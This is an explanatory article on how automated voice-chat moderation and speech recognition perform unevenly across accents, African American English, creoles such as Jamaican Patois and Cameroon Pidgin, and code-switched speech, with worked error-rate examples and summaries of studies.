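# Accent, dialect and code-switching disparities in automated speech moderation

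## How speech is moderated automatically, and how speech varies

Automated speech moderation uses software to decide whether spoken words break a platform's rules. Game companies apply it to voice chat, and video platforms apply it to uploads and live streams. The rules typically forbid hate speech, harassment, threats and sexual content. The software makes more mistakes with some speakers than with others. It may misjudge someone who speaks a regional or ethnic variety of English or a creole such as Jamaican Patois, or who mixes languages while talking, in cases where it would judge a newsreader correctly. Most research on the problem concerns speech recognition or text filters, which many moderation systems use, and much less of it tests voice moderation itself.

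For example, a Jamaican player who has just lost a match in a shooting game might laugh and tell a friend on the other team, "Good game, but mi a go kill yuh next round." The Patois part means "I'm going to kill you", but between friends in this game it is a cheerful request for a rematch. How a moderation system classifies the sentence depends on how the system is built.

### Three kinds of system

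In a cascade, automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns speech into text, and a text classifier then scores the transcript. Suppose an ASR system trained mainly on American English produces "good game but me I go kill you next round". The classifier receives only those words, so it has "kill you" but not the laugh. If the ASR instead transcribed "kill you" as "call you", even a real threat could pass as harmless. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an account of how TikTok builds its moderation model, describes cascades failing in both directions. They miss some violations because the evidence was in the sound and never reached the transcript, and they penalize some harmless speech because the transcript kept the risky words but lost the context.

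Blizzard runs a cascade in its shooting game Overwatch 2. It makes a temporary recording of voice chat, transcribes it with speech-to-text software and checks the transcript with its chat review tools. It deletes the audio quickly, so it asks players to report abuse as it happens.

A direct audio classifier takes a short sound clip and, without transcribing it, returns a score for each type of violation, for example 0.62 for bullying and 0.03 for discrimination. The platform chooses a threshold, and the system flags any clip that scores above it. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* describes a classifier of this type on a gaming platform popular with children. Because the classifier works from audio, laughter, loudness and pronunciation can all affect the score. A model trained on little Patois therefore has little basis for scoring our sentence.

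Some products do not fit a single category, such as ToxMod, which the Boston start-up Modulate sells to game studios. *Hearing the Problem*, a New York University case study (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2025), describes it as analysing voice clips directly instead of transcribing them. But *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (2025), which draws on ToxMod data from Call of Duty, lists transcribed content among the signals ToxMod uses, along with emotion and volume. Modulate's chief executive, Mike Pappas, told Olaizola Rosenblat that the software first looks for early signs of trouble, such as shouting or crying, and only then analyses a conversation closely. It may use a transcript at that later stage, so both accounts could be accurate.

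An audio language model is a large language model that takes speech as input and can transcribe it, answer questions about it or judge it. A platform can give the model the clip and the written rule and ask whether the clip breaks the rule. The model may take the laugh and the game into account, or it may misinterpret the Patois and give fluent reasons for a wrong verdict. The benchmark *AHELM* (2025) includes a test in which general-purpose models sort clips into toxic and harmless. The most accurate, a late-2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini Audio, was right 87.4% of the time. Ye and colleagues describe a similar model that TikTok built. It processes sound together with video frames and accompanying text, and is in production use in more than 100 languages.

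### After a flag

A text filter can stop a message before anyone reads it, but live speech reaches other players before software has finished scoring it. Roblox (2025) says voice "can't be blocked in the same way", so it shows offenders an on-screen warning, and says its classifier needs 15 seconds to act. Speech also leaves no record unless someone makes one. *Moderation Challenges in Voice-based Online Communities on Discord* (2021), based on interviews with 25 volunteer moderators, treats this as a problem that voice shares with virtual reality and other live settings.

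Roblox (2026) reported that its voice system handles 10,000 requests a second at peak. At the $0.40 an hour listed in slides on the US National Academies website, a platform with 100 million hours of voice chat a month would spend about half a billion dollars a year on transcription. A cascade also adds delay. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) reports 180 to 220 milliseconds for transcription with a small model, plus 50 to 100 milliseconds for the text check. That delay is a problem for a voice assistant that has to reply at once, but is hardly noticeable in a warning that arrives seconds later. For game chat, the cost of transcribing everything is probably a stronger reason than delay to look for an alternative.

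The first penalty is usually mild. At Roblox, a second model uses the classifier's output to choose the consequence, starting with a warning and escalating if the behaviour continues. Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) reports over 8 million warnings since the release of Black Ops 6, and over 8.3 million enforcements, a figure that combines voice chat, text chat and offensive usernames. Mutes come after warnings. Unity, whose software many studios use to build games, has moderation tools that let a muted player listen to a conversation but not take part. The mute takes effect immediately, and the default lengths range from one day to permanent. Bans for speech alone can be rare. *The State of Voice Moderation*, an undated post from the social gaming platform Rec Room, puts them at about one player in 135,000.

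People review some of these decisions. ToxMod ranks the incidents it flags by risk and passes them to the game company's staff. At Roblox, the median time to action for escalated cases is about 10 minutes because human moderators review them, according to PYMNTS's *Roblox Uses AI to Filter Billions of User Interactions in Real Time*. PC Gamer reported that two Roblox managers conceded at a developers' conference that humans still sometimes do better than the software. Other checks come only after the penalty. Rocket League, a car-football game, emails sanctioned players the rule they broke and a link to an appeal page, but a player with a short mute may have served most of it by then.

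### How speech varies

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language. A Bostonian and a Texan, for example, may differ in whether they pronounce the r's in "park the car". A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed dialect that many African Americans speak. Its grammar distinguishes "he be camping that corner", which means that he does it habitually, from "he camping that corner", which means that he is doing it now. A listener who takes "be" for a mistake will miss this difference.

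Everyone has an accent, including people who believe they have none. In *Everyone has an accent*, Markl and Lai reviewed how papers at Interspeech, a major speech technology conference, used the word "accent" between 2004 and 2022. Some papers referred to "unaccented" speech, a label that makes little sense to a linguist and usually means the most prestigious variety. Markl and Lai write that all accents are "equally valid" as language, but that society values some more than others.

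"Standard" is likewise a social judgement about who speaks a variety, not a measure of its quality. Mainstream US English, the prestige American variety on which engineers train and test most speech systems, is no more regular than AAE. Linguists use the term "standard language ideology" for the belief that the prestige variety is correct and the others are improper. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) argue that speech technology reflects this belief because its training recordings favour prestigious varieties. Collecting whatever recordings are easiest to get is enough to cause this, even if nobody at the company holds the belief.

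A pidgin is a contact language that people create when they need to communicate but share no language. At first it is nobody's mother tongue. Russian traders and Norwegian fishermen in the Arctic once used Russenorsk, in which "moja på tvoja", roughly "I in yours", meant "I speak your language". A creole is a full native language that grew out of such contact. In Jamaican Patois, which is a creole, "dem a come" means "they are coming", and the particle "a" marks the ongoing action that English marks with "are" and "-ing". The names can mislead, because Nigerian Pidgin, in which "wetin dey happen?" means "what's happening?", is still called a pidgin although some Nigerians now grow up speaking it as a first language.

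Code-switching is moving between two or more languages within a conversation or sentence. A bilingual player who shouts "cúbreme, I'm reloading" is asking for cover in Spanish and explaining why in English.

Describing the Jamaican player's sentence takes several of these terms. "I'm going to kill you next round", said with Jamaican vowels, would be English in a Jamaican accent. "Mi a go kill yuh" is Patois, which has its own pronoun and way of marking the future. Going from "good game, but" to "mi a go" is therefore code-switching, even though most of the words on both sides have English roots. "Next round" could belong to either language. Many Jamaicans also use forms that lie in between, such as "me going to kill you", and linguists speak of a creole continuum instead of a sharp border. Mixed sentences like the player's are a problem for language identification, the step in which software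 labels the language someone is speaking, because any single label is wrong for part of the sentence. Whether speech is classed as accented English or Patois also affects how the software could be improved. More recordings of Jamaican-accented English might help it recognize "good game", but would contain few examples of "mi a go".

### Counting the errors

The usual measure of transcription is word error rate (WER). An evaluator compares the software's transcript with a correct one and counts the words that the software substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). The total, divided by the number of words actually spoken (N), is the rate:

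WER = (S + D + I) / N

If someone says "he be camping that corner" and the software transcribes it as "he camping the corner now", it has deleted "be", substituted "the" for "that" and inserted "now". Three errors in five spoken words give a WER of 60%. The rate can exceed 100%. If the software transcribes the Jamaican greeting "wagwan" as "what one", it has made one substitution and one insertion for a single spoken word, which gives a WER of 200%.

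WER gives every word the same weight. A lost "the" costs as much as a lost slur, and the deleted "be" above counts for no more than the stray "now", although it changed a habit into a current event. Moderation therefore needs measures of its own, which count decisions. Imagine 1,000 clips of voice chat, 50 of which really do break the rules:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 40 | 10 | 50 |
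| Harmless | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real violations that the system catches, which here is 40 / 50, or 80%, with ten violations missed. The false positive rate is the share of harmless clips that the system flags, which is 38 / 950, or 4%. Precision is the share of flagged clips that really are violations, which is 40 / 78, or about 51%. Nearly half of the flags are wrong even though the system leaves 96% of harmless clips alone, because harmless clips are so much more common than violations. Roblox gives the same warning about its own classifier, whose strong test results came from recordings with an unusually large share of violations. False flags are more likely in everyday chat.

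Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. With a higher threshold, the same system might catch only 30 of the 50 violations but wrongly flag just 10 harmless clips. Recall would fall to 60%, precision would rise to 75%, and the false positive rate would drop to about 1%.

These measures can diverge from WER. Ye and colleagues trained two versions of their model on the same total budget, one with the emphasis on transcription and the other with more training on other listening tasks and on answering questions about audio. The first had a lower error rate on a recognition test in 18 languages, 20.3% against 29.9%, but the second was better at moderation. On a scale that combines precision and recall across all thresholds, where 1 is a perfect score, the second version reached 0.565 against 0.459 for sexual content and 0.580 against 0.517 for violence. Ye and colleagues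 tested moderation directly, but their model works on the sound. In a cascade, the text classifier has only the transcript, so transcription errors probably matter more there.

An overall false positive rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose that 100 of the 950 harmless clips come from Patois speakers, and that 18 of the 38 false flags are of their speech. Their false positive rate is 18% and everyone else's is about 2.4%, but the overall rate is still 4%. Definitions of fairness differ on which rates should match between groups.

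Waiting for several flags before punishing anyone helps less than it seems to, because the same error can recur. Rec Room reasons that if 5% of its flags are wrong, a player flagged ten times is guilty with 99.999999999% confidence. That calculation assumes the errors are independent, but an accent or grammar that causes one error is present every time the person talks. If the software misjudges "mi a go kill yuh" tonight, it will probably do so again tomorrow, so all ten flags may come from the same mistake.

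Such a player risks being wrongly warned and then muted, which in many team games removes their means of coordinating with teammates. Blizzard's *Defense Matrix* reports that many players correct their behaviour immediately after a warning. A player who has done nothing wrong can only do so by avoiding Patois or not speaking at all.

The second harm is being left unprotected. The system may never flag someone who harasses the same player in Patois, because it cannot recognize the words of the threat or was not trained on the meaning of the insult. The target has to put up with the abuse, report it by hand or leave the game. One person can suffer both harms. Lowering the threshold for flagging speech might catch more of the abuse, but it would also flag more of that person's own harmless talk.

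## How well speech recognition hears different varieties of English

In a cascade, both harms can begin with a transcription error. The best-known test of how speech recognition handles different groups of English speakers is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020). The researchers ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through commercial software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They cut the interviews into snippets averaging 17 seconds and matched 2,141 snippets from each group by length and by the speaker's age and gender.

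The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five systems had higher error rates for Black speakers. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's, the least accurate, had 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest error rate, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women. The difference was largest among the worst transcripts. If a transcript with a WER above 50% is considered useless, 23% of Black speakers' snippets fell into that category, compared with 1.6% of white speakers' snippets.

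The companies have since replaced or updated those systems, so the figures are out of date. Koenecke and colleagues' explanation for them is still disputed. Speech recognition systems of that period had two main parts. An acoustic model estimated which speech sounds were in the recording. A language model estimated which words were likely to follow one another, which helped to distinguish between, say, "four" and "for". Newer systems such as OpenAI's Whisper use a single network for both tasks.

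Koenecke and colleagues looked for the source of the gap between Black and white speakers in each part of the speech recognition systems. Vocabulary could not explain it, since Google's software included at least 98.7% of the words that Black speakers used and 98.6% of those that white speakers used. The researchers had no access to the companies' language models, so they measured the perplexity of public ones such as GPT-2. Perplexity is roughly the number of words that are plausible at each point in a sentence, according to the model. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers' transcripts and 55 for the white speakers', so the Black speakers' wording was, if anything, easier to predict.

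To test whether the sound of the speech explained the gap in error rates, Koenecke and colleagues found 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said. The error rate was still about twice as high for the Black speakers, at 13% against 7% with Microsoft's software and 28% against 12% with Apple's. The researchers concluded that the acoustic models were mostly responsible, probably because developers had trained them on too little speech from Black Americans.

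The researchers removed expletives before scoring because the five systems handled them differently. The study's error rates therefore leave out many of the words that a moderation filter looks for, which limits their usefulness to moderators.

### Dialect or microphone

Matching the phrases controls for wording but not for regional accent or recording quality. The Black speakers' interviews came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), which covers several parts of the United States, while the white speakers' came from a separate project in California. An accent from the eastern states or a poor microphone could raise the error rate even if the software transcribed AAE well.

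The results by site help to separate these explanations. To measure dialect density, a linguist counted the AAE features in 50 snippets from each of the three CORAAL sites and divided the count by the number of words. One Princeville speaker said, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name." The linguist counted five features in those 13 words, including the "done" that marks a completed action, for a density of 5 / 13, or 0.38.

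| Site | Speakers | Recording | Average dialect density | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | Cassette, 2004 | 0.19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | Digital, 2016 | 0.088 | 31% |
| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | Digital, 2016 | 0.047 | 20% |
| Sacramento, California | 17 white | Digital, 2014 | not counted | 18% |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | Digital, 2017 | not counted | 15% |

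The error rate rises with the density of African American English (AAE) features, and the Rochester speakers, who used few of them, had almost the same error rate as the white speakers in Sacramento. Both findings favour dialect as the explanation for the differences in error rate. But the Princeville speakers had the highest dialect density and were the only ones recorded on cassette tape, so recording quality may also have contributed to their error rate.

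Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, compared the Princeville tapes with documentary interviews of Princeville residents, which covered similar everyday topics but were recorded with professional equipment. Whisper's error rate was 56% on the tapes but 29% on 316 utterances from the film, not far above its 25% to 27% on digital recordings from two places in Georgia. Recording quality could account for about half of the errors on the tapes. The true share may be smaller, because people may speak more carefully to a film crew than to a linguist, and Li and colleagues did not test for that.

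Li and colleagues also found that Princeville speech differs from speech at the other sites. They trained a small language model on the written transcripts from each site and measured how well it predicted the transcripts from the others. Nearly all the models did worst on Princeville. A noisy tape has little effect on a transcript that a person has typed and checked, so this result points to the language itself. They conclude that dialect and recording quality both matter. They did not repeat the comparison between Black and white speakers, so nobody knows how much of the original 16-point gap came from the tapes. Some of it probably did, but the Washington interviews were digital and their median error rate was still about twice Humboldt County's.

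Region is the other possible confounder. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) removed it by using only speakers from Washington State. Everyone read the same words in the same frame, "write ... today", and the recordings were of consistently high quality. Averaged over four commercial systems as they stood in 2022, the word error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama Nation and 23% for Mexican Americans.

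A gap remains when region, wording and equipment are the same, but it is much smaller than in 2020. Single words read aloud are easier to recognize than conversation and contain no AAE grammar, which may explain some of the difference. Each group also had only four speakers, so one person whose speech the software often gets wrong can move a group's average by several points. The gap between Black and white speakers was 10 points for both Apple's and Google's systems, 2 for Amazon's and zero for IBM's.

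### Systems released since 2021

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked whether the gap between accents has shrunk as the technology has improved. They tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech to Meta's Omnilingual, on eight datasets of accented English. For each dataset, they measured the gap in word error rate (WER) between the accent with the highest average WER and a standard accent. The standard was Mainstream US English in seven datasets and standard southern British English in the other. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 points for Irish speakers to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

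The gap declined significantly over time on only two of the eight datasets. One contains accents from Britain and Ireland, and the gap on it widened again with the most recent releases. With Omnilingual, the newest system, it was 9.2 points, the average for the whole period. The other dataset contains English sentences read by people from six language backgrounds. Even the system that did best with its Vietnamese speakers had a gap of 10 points.

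Newer models also sometimes did worse. Moving from one of OpenAI's Whisper models to MMS, which Meta released five months later, raised the error rate by 65 points for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, on one list of simple English sentences. Setbacks for Mainstream US English were much smaller. A platform that changes its transcription software could therefore make transcription much less accurate for some users while overall accuracy barely changes. Some errors affect words that matter for filtering. When an Irish speaker read a sentence about apps that promote "gratuitous violence", Google's Chirp 3, from October 2025, transcribed it correctly, but Omnilingual, released a month later, produced "gratuitous flylence".

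These gaps are larger than those a typical speaker with an accent would experience, because Metzger and colleagues always measured against the worst-served group. The collection behind four of the eight datasets has 102 second-language speakers from 21 backgrounds, about five each, so the result for the worst-served accent may partly reflect a few individuals. In the only dataset of unscripted speech, the American baseline is a single recording that one of the researchers made. Most of the speakers learned English as a second language, and no dataset treats AAE, a creole or code-switching as a separate category. The comparison also orders systems by release date without accounting for their different purposes. Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, so a decline in English accuracy was less of a failure than it would have been for Whisper.

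Al-Ali, Marew and colleagues (2026), in *CARB*, got a similar result with a different design. People from 54 countries recorded the same short English texts, and three English tutors rated the strength of each person's accent. Across eight systems, WER was roughly twice as high for speakers the tutors rated as heavily accented as for those they rated as native. The tutors also judged whether each of 402 recordings from two of the speakers was acceptable as English. Whisper, which did best on this test, made errors in about 40% of the accented recordings that the tutors accepted.

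Error rates also depended heavily on the length of the utterance, running from 7% to 24% for whole sentences but from 34% to 68% for single words, where the software has no surrounding words to use as context. Game chat is full of short calls such as "behind" and "reload", so error rates from interviews and audiobooks may understate how many errors a system makes when moderating it.

Metzger and colleagues partly blame the slow progress on how developers test their systems. They counted 61 evaluations on English speech in the technical reports for the 16 systems, and only 12 used data chosen with accent diversity in mind. Mainstream US English was always included. Supporting many languages does not guarantee testing on diverse accents. Omnilingual supports more than 1,600 languages, but its developers used none of the accent-diverse English tests.

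Even a varied test set can hide a problem if the developer reports only a single average. VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches from the European Parliament, has 29 hours of accented English among 1,800 transcribed hours. If the error rate on those 29 hours rose from 10% to 30%, the average for a test set with the same proportions would rise by only about 0.3 points, which a developer could easily mistake for random variation.

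### Which features cause the errors

Group averages do not show which parts of a person's speech the software gets wrong. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) examined two features of AAE separately. They ran 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers from CORAAL through five openly available systems.

One feature is consonant cluster reduction, in which a speaker drops the last consonant of a group, as in "tes'" for "test". Speakers of most varieties of English do this sometimes, especially before another consonant, as in "tes' drive". The other is the null copula, the omission of "is" or "are" in sentences such as "she happy" or "they walking too fast". AAE speakers can omit the verb only where speakers of Mainstream US English could contract it, as in "she's happy". They don't omit it at the end of "I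 know who she is", because it can't be contracted there.

Cluster reduction mainly affected the word in which it occurred. The odds that a system transcribed the word exactly were 1.2 to 2.2 times as high when the speaker pronounced the full cluster. Cluster reduction added at most about 3 points to the word error rate of the whole utterance, and for four of the five systems this effect disappeared once Mojarad and Tang counted each utterance only once. An earlier paper on AAE, *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025), also found only a small effect.

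The null copula raised the error rate far more. In utterances without a cluster, the WER was between 9.7 and 13.6 points higher when the speaker left out "is" or "are". The system could not have misheard a verb that was never spoken, so the extra errors must be words it added or other words it got wrong. Mojarad and Tang did not check which, but they found that a missing copula made the system less likely to transcribe cluster words elsewhere in the utterance correctly.

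A likely reason is that current systems rely heavily on the usual order of words. Mojarad and Tang cite an experiment by Magaro and colleagues (2026) in which Whisper and two other systems beat human listeners at recognizing coherent sentences but only matched them when the surrounding words were scrambled. To a system trained on standard English, "she happy" is also a slightly unusual sequence of words. GPT-2 had the same difficulty in 2020, when Koenecke and colleagues measured a perplexity of 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor".

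Many AAE utterances contain both a missing copula and a reduced consonant cluster. Mojarad and Tang found that the effects of the two features add rather than compound. If an utterance loses 12 points for a missing copula and 2 for a reduced cluster, one with both loses about 14. The data are compatible with a combined effect up to 8 points below the sum or 4 points above it. Compounding had been a reasonable concern because a misrecognized word gives the software worse context for the next, so one error can cause another. Earlier researchers had seen "be comin'" transcribed as "became".

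Mojarad and Tang measured cluster reduction only roughly. They used software to label each cluster as full or reduced, and it agreed with one human annotator on 64% of a sample of words and with another on 41%. The two annotators agreed with each other on only 60%. Labelling errors on that scale usually make a real effect look smaller. The scoring method tends to make it look larger, because a system that writes "tes" for "tes'" has recorded the sound faithfully but is marked wrong when the reference transcript has "test". The copula labels were much more reliable because people checked them by hand. However, utterances without a copula may also contain other AAE features, which may account for some of the 10 to 14 points.

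Differences in how often features occur could reconcile this result with that of Koenecke and colleagues, who attributed the gap to pronunciation rather than grammar. The snippets that the linguist coded for the 2020 study averaged 3.5 features of AAE pronunciation but only 0.5 features of AAE grammar. A rare feature can greatly reduce accuracy where it occurs and still contribute little to the average gap between groups. For moderation, errors in single utterances may matter more than the average gap, since a filter classifies one utterance or clip at a time.

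Vowels are another source of error. Scott and colleagues found that errors for African American speakers clustered around particular vowels. For instance, when speakers pronounced "pen" like "pin", the software transcribed it as "pin". *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) found a similar problem with Appalachian English. It compared people from eastern Tennessee with people from central Pennsylvania who read the same two passages aloud. The software misrecognized more of the Tennessee speakers' sounds, and the Southern Vowel Shift accounted for 50.2% of the vowel errors in their recordings. The shift is a chain of changes in the speech of many Southerners in which, for example, the vowel of "bet" moves towards that of "bait".

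The software in that study was DARLA, a tool that linguists use to analyse vowels, so the size of the gap may not carry over to commercial products. *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition*, which also used DARLA on speech from the Appalachian region, reports a WER of 59.5% for Southern English and 47.2% for Midland English. Both rates are too high for a usable moderation transcript. But any speech recogniser will tend to write the wrong word when one vowel moves into the space it associates with another, unless the context rules that word out.

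### Will larger models close the gap?

Many developers expect the problem to fade as they train larger models on more speech, and some evidence supports this. Li and colleagues measured an average WER of about 22% for Whisper on CORAAL. Koenecke and colleagues had found 35% for the commercial systems of 2020, on a different selection from the same collection. In Mojarad and Tang's comparison, a small version of Whisper had the lowest error rate, 28.5%, against 42% to 56% for the other four systems. It had the fewest parameters of the neural models whose sizes they list, but OpenAI had trained it on 680,000 hours of varied internet recordings, and none of the others had learned from more than a few thousand hours of transcribed speech. More data, at least, seems to have helped AAE speakers a good deal.

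Lower error rates for AAE speakers do not necessarily narrow the gap, because error rates for other speakers fall too. Mojarad and Tang tested this with two pairs of related systems. In the first pair, both models had the same training data, but one had more than three times as many parameters. The larger model had a lower overall WER (42.1% compared with 47.9%) but a higher penalty for a missing copula (13.0 points compared with 11.1). In the second pair, one system had ten times as much training data as the other. Its WER was 1.1 points lower, but its copula penalty was 13.6 points, compared with 9.7. The differences in the penalties may be due to chance, but neither comparison suggests that the penalty shrank. Whisper's penalty was 11.7 points, about the same as the other systems', although its overall error rate was far lower.

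These models were old or small, so they don't show what happens with the largest ones. Metzger and colleagues tested bigger and newer systems and found no reliable improvement on six of their eight datasets. With only 16 systems, their statistical tests could have missed a slow decline, but would probably have detected a rapid one. Al-Ali and colleagues also found that larger models were not always more accurate. An Nvidia model with 0.6 billion parameters had a WER of 12.4%, while another Nvidia model with 2.5 billion had 16%. The two also differ in design and training, so this shows only that other choices can outweigh size.

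Part of the disagreement is about how to measure the gap, because error rates can fall for every group while the ratio between them rises. Suppose a new system cuts the WER from 20% to 12% for one group and from 10% to 4% for another. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the first group's error rate goes from twice the other's to three times. Mojarad and Tang cite a study by Roll and Graham (2025) in which the relative gap for second-language speakers widened as systems became larger and more accurate. The ratio shows how unevenly the remaining errors are distributed, but the absolute rate matters more for a player whose speech goes through a cascade, because it determines how many of their words reach the classifier intact.

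The composition of additional training data matters more than its amount. Mojarad and Tang cite Deas and colleagues (2025), who estimate that African American English (AAE) makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open collections of training text, and that common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream English. Adding more data with the same composition doesn't increase AAE's share, so the model still learns that "she happy" is improbable. Changing the mixture can reduce the disparity without a larger model. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) reports that additional training on selected AAE speech cut one system's relative disparity by 38.9%.

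On this evidence, larger models will probably keep reducing errors for most speakers, but there is little reason to expect size alone to remove the differences in error rates between speakers. The newest system in any of these tests dates from November 2025. The most capable audio models of 2026 could do better, but their developers would have to test them on these varieties to find out.

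## Creoles and mixed-language speech

All of the speech in those tests was some form of English. Software that handles many languages must first identify which one a clip contains. Whisper, for example, uses the first 30 seconds of a recording to pick the most probable language from a list of about 100, then writes its transcript in that language. This works only if the clip is in one language and that language is on the list. The list includes neither Jamaican Patois nor Cameroon Pidgin. It includes both Spanish and English, but Whisper would pick only one of them for a player who says "cúbreme, I'm reloading".

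When the language label is wrong, the transcript usually is too, because software that labels Patois as Swahili will match the sounds to Swahili words. A platform that runs a cascade may also use the label to choose a text filter, and would then send the meaningless transcript to a Swahili filter. The studies below tested language identification and speech recognition, the steps before a cascade's decision, but not moderation systems themselves.

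### Mistaking an accent for a language

Language identification can fail even on English, which every major system supports. *Improving Language Identification of Accented Speech* (Kukk and Alumäe, 2022) reports that accuracy falls as a speaker's accent gets stronger. For *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, Bafna and Wiesner (2025) trained a common type of identification model on 6,600 hours of YouTube speech in 107 languages. On one public collection of recordings, it identified English correctly 87.6% of the time for British, American and Canadian accents, but only 55.8% for second-language accents. Its errors often reflected the speaker's background. Of the Dutch-accented English clips it misidentified in a collection of conversations, it labelled 82.6% as Dutch. It also labelled a third of the misidentified Polish-accented German clips as Polish.

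Bafna and Wiesner think that language identification models recognize accents instead of languages. Languages differ in their words and grammar, which take a second or more to hear, whereas an accent is audible in single sounds. To test this, they cut recordings into short pieces and reversed their order. With quarter-second pieces, which break up most words, one model lost only 2.7% of its accuracy on American English and 4.4% on other accents, so it rarely needed intact words. Another model lost 37% of its accuracy on the other accents, so it depended on longer stretches of speech. That model was also the best of the three tested at identifying accented English in the original recordings.

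Kim, Lee and colleagues tested the language identifier in Meta's MMS (*Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification*, 2026). The version that covers 4,017 languages labelled only 14% of 3,035 clips of Indian-accented English as English. In two other collections of second-language speech, it labelled 57% and 93% of clips correctly. Most of the wrong labels named the speaker's first language or a language related to or in contact with it, such as Punjabi or Telugu for a Hindi speaker.

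Other systems have different weak points. In *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026), a small version of Whisper correctly identified 96.7% of English clips from India and South Asia, nearly as many as from the United States (98.5%), but only 75.2% for Singaporean English, 74.5% for Filipino English and 61.4% for Malaysian English. Kim and colleagues used different recordings, so the two results for Indian speakers are not strictly comparable. But they differ by more than 80 points, which suggests that a platform has to test the particular identifier it uses.

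Kim and colleagues also found a correction that needs no retraining. The model turns each clip into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. Native English clips lie in one region and native clips of the speakers' first languages in another, with accented English in between. The researchers worked out the direction that leads from one native group to the other, and then removed each clip's position along that direction before the model chose a language. If x is the clip's point and û is the direction, written as an arrow of length one, the corrected point is

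x′ = x − (û · x) û

Across the five versions of the identifier, the share of Indian-accented clips labelled as English rose by 51 to 71 percentage points, while the results for native speech hardly changed. The method depends on "English" being the correct label. For Patois there may be no correct label available, and a clip in two languages has more than one.

### Cameroon Pidgin and Camfranglais

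Cameroon Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English, and by one estimate half of Cameroon's population speaks it in some form. Camfranglais mixes French, English, Pidgin and local languages. Ebika (2026), in *CamSpokenNLI*, a small collection of test recordings, used the same 114 everyday situations for both varieties. He recorded one sentence per situation in each variety, speaking all of them himself into a phone in a quiet room. He then ran the recordings through Whisper three times: with automatic language detection, with the language fixed as English and with it fixed as French. These are the word error rates of the largest version he tested, Large-v3:

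| Language setting | Cameroon Pidgin | Camfranglais |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 80.6% | 64.9% |
| English | 66.6% | 93.9% |
| French | 98.3% | 45.5% |

On the automatic setting, Whisper labelled 53 of the 114 Pidgin recordings as Yoruba, 40 as Swahili and only 9 as English. Yoruba is spoken in neighbouring Nigeria, but Swahili is an East African language. Whisper labelled 54 of the Camfranglais recordings as French and 24 as Haitian Creole, the French-based creole on its list of languages.

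The language label can greatly affect the transcript. Whisper identified "ma phone e screen crack crack very badly" as Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, and produced a string of Japanese, Greek, Cyrillic and Chinese characters that ended in the name "Pritzker". An English text filter could do nothing with that output. With the language fixed as English, Whisper produced "My phone is screen crack crack very badly", which gets six of the eight words right. Fourteen of the 114 automatic Pidgin transcripts contained letters from outside the Latin alphabet, compared with two when Ebika fixed the language as English.

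Most of the errors remained even with the best language setting, which removed 14 of the 81 points of error for Pidgin and 19 of the 65 for Camfranglais. Some of the remaining errors came from local words. When Ebika mentioned the "president fo njangi house", referring to a njangi, or savings club, Whisper transcribed the phrase as a person's name, "President Funjangi". A platform also can't easily set the language in advance, because the wrong choice produces more errors than automatic detection. When set to French, Whisper made nearly as many errors on Pidgin as there were words.

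Ebika calls the collection a pilot, and because it has only one speaker, it can't show how error rates vary among Cameroonians. Whisper might also have identified the language more often if each clip had contained more than one sentence. The clips averaged under four seconds, though many calls in a game are no longer than that.

### Training on Jamaican Patois

Whisper was not trained to transcribe Cameroon Pidgin, so its poor results don't show how well it could do after training on a creole. Madden, Stone and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*, using 5,110 hand-transcribed clips of Jamaican songs, 42.6 hours in all. Whisper Large had an error rate of 89% on the songs, compared with about 5% on standard English. The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller versions of Whisper, continuing their training on the new recordings.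 After 40 hours of Patois, the Medium version had an error rate of 30%. Even Tiny, the smallest, reached 70%, well below the rate for Large without fine-tuning.

They summarized their results in a scaling law, a formula that predicts the error rate from the size of the model and the amount of training data:

WER = 158.06 × M^-0.255 × D^-0.269

M is the number of parameters and D is the number of hours of Patois. Whisper Medium has 769 million parameters, so with 40 hours the formula gives 32%, close to the 30% that Madden and colleagues measured.

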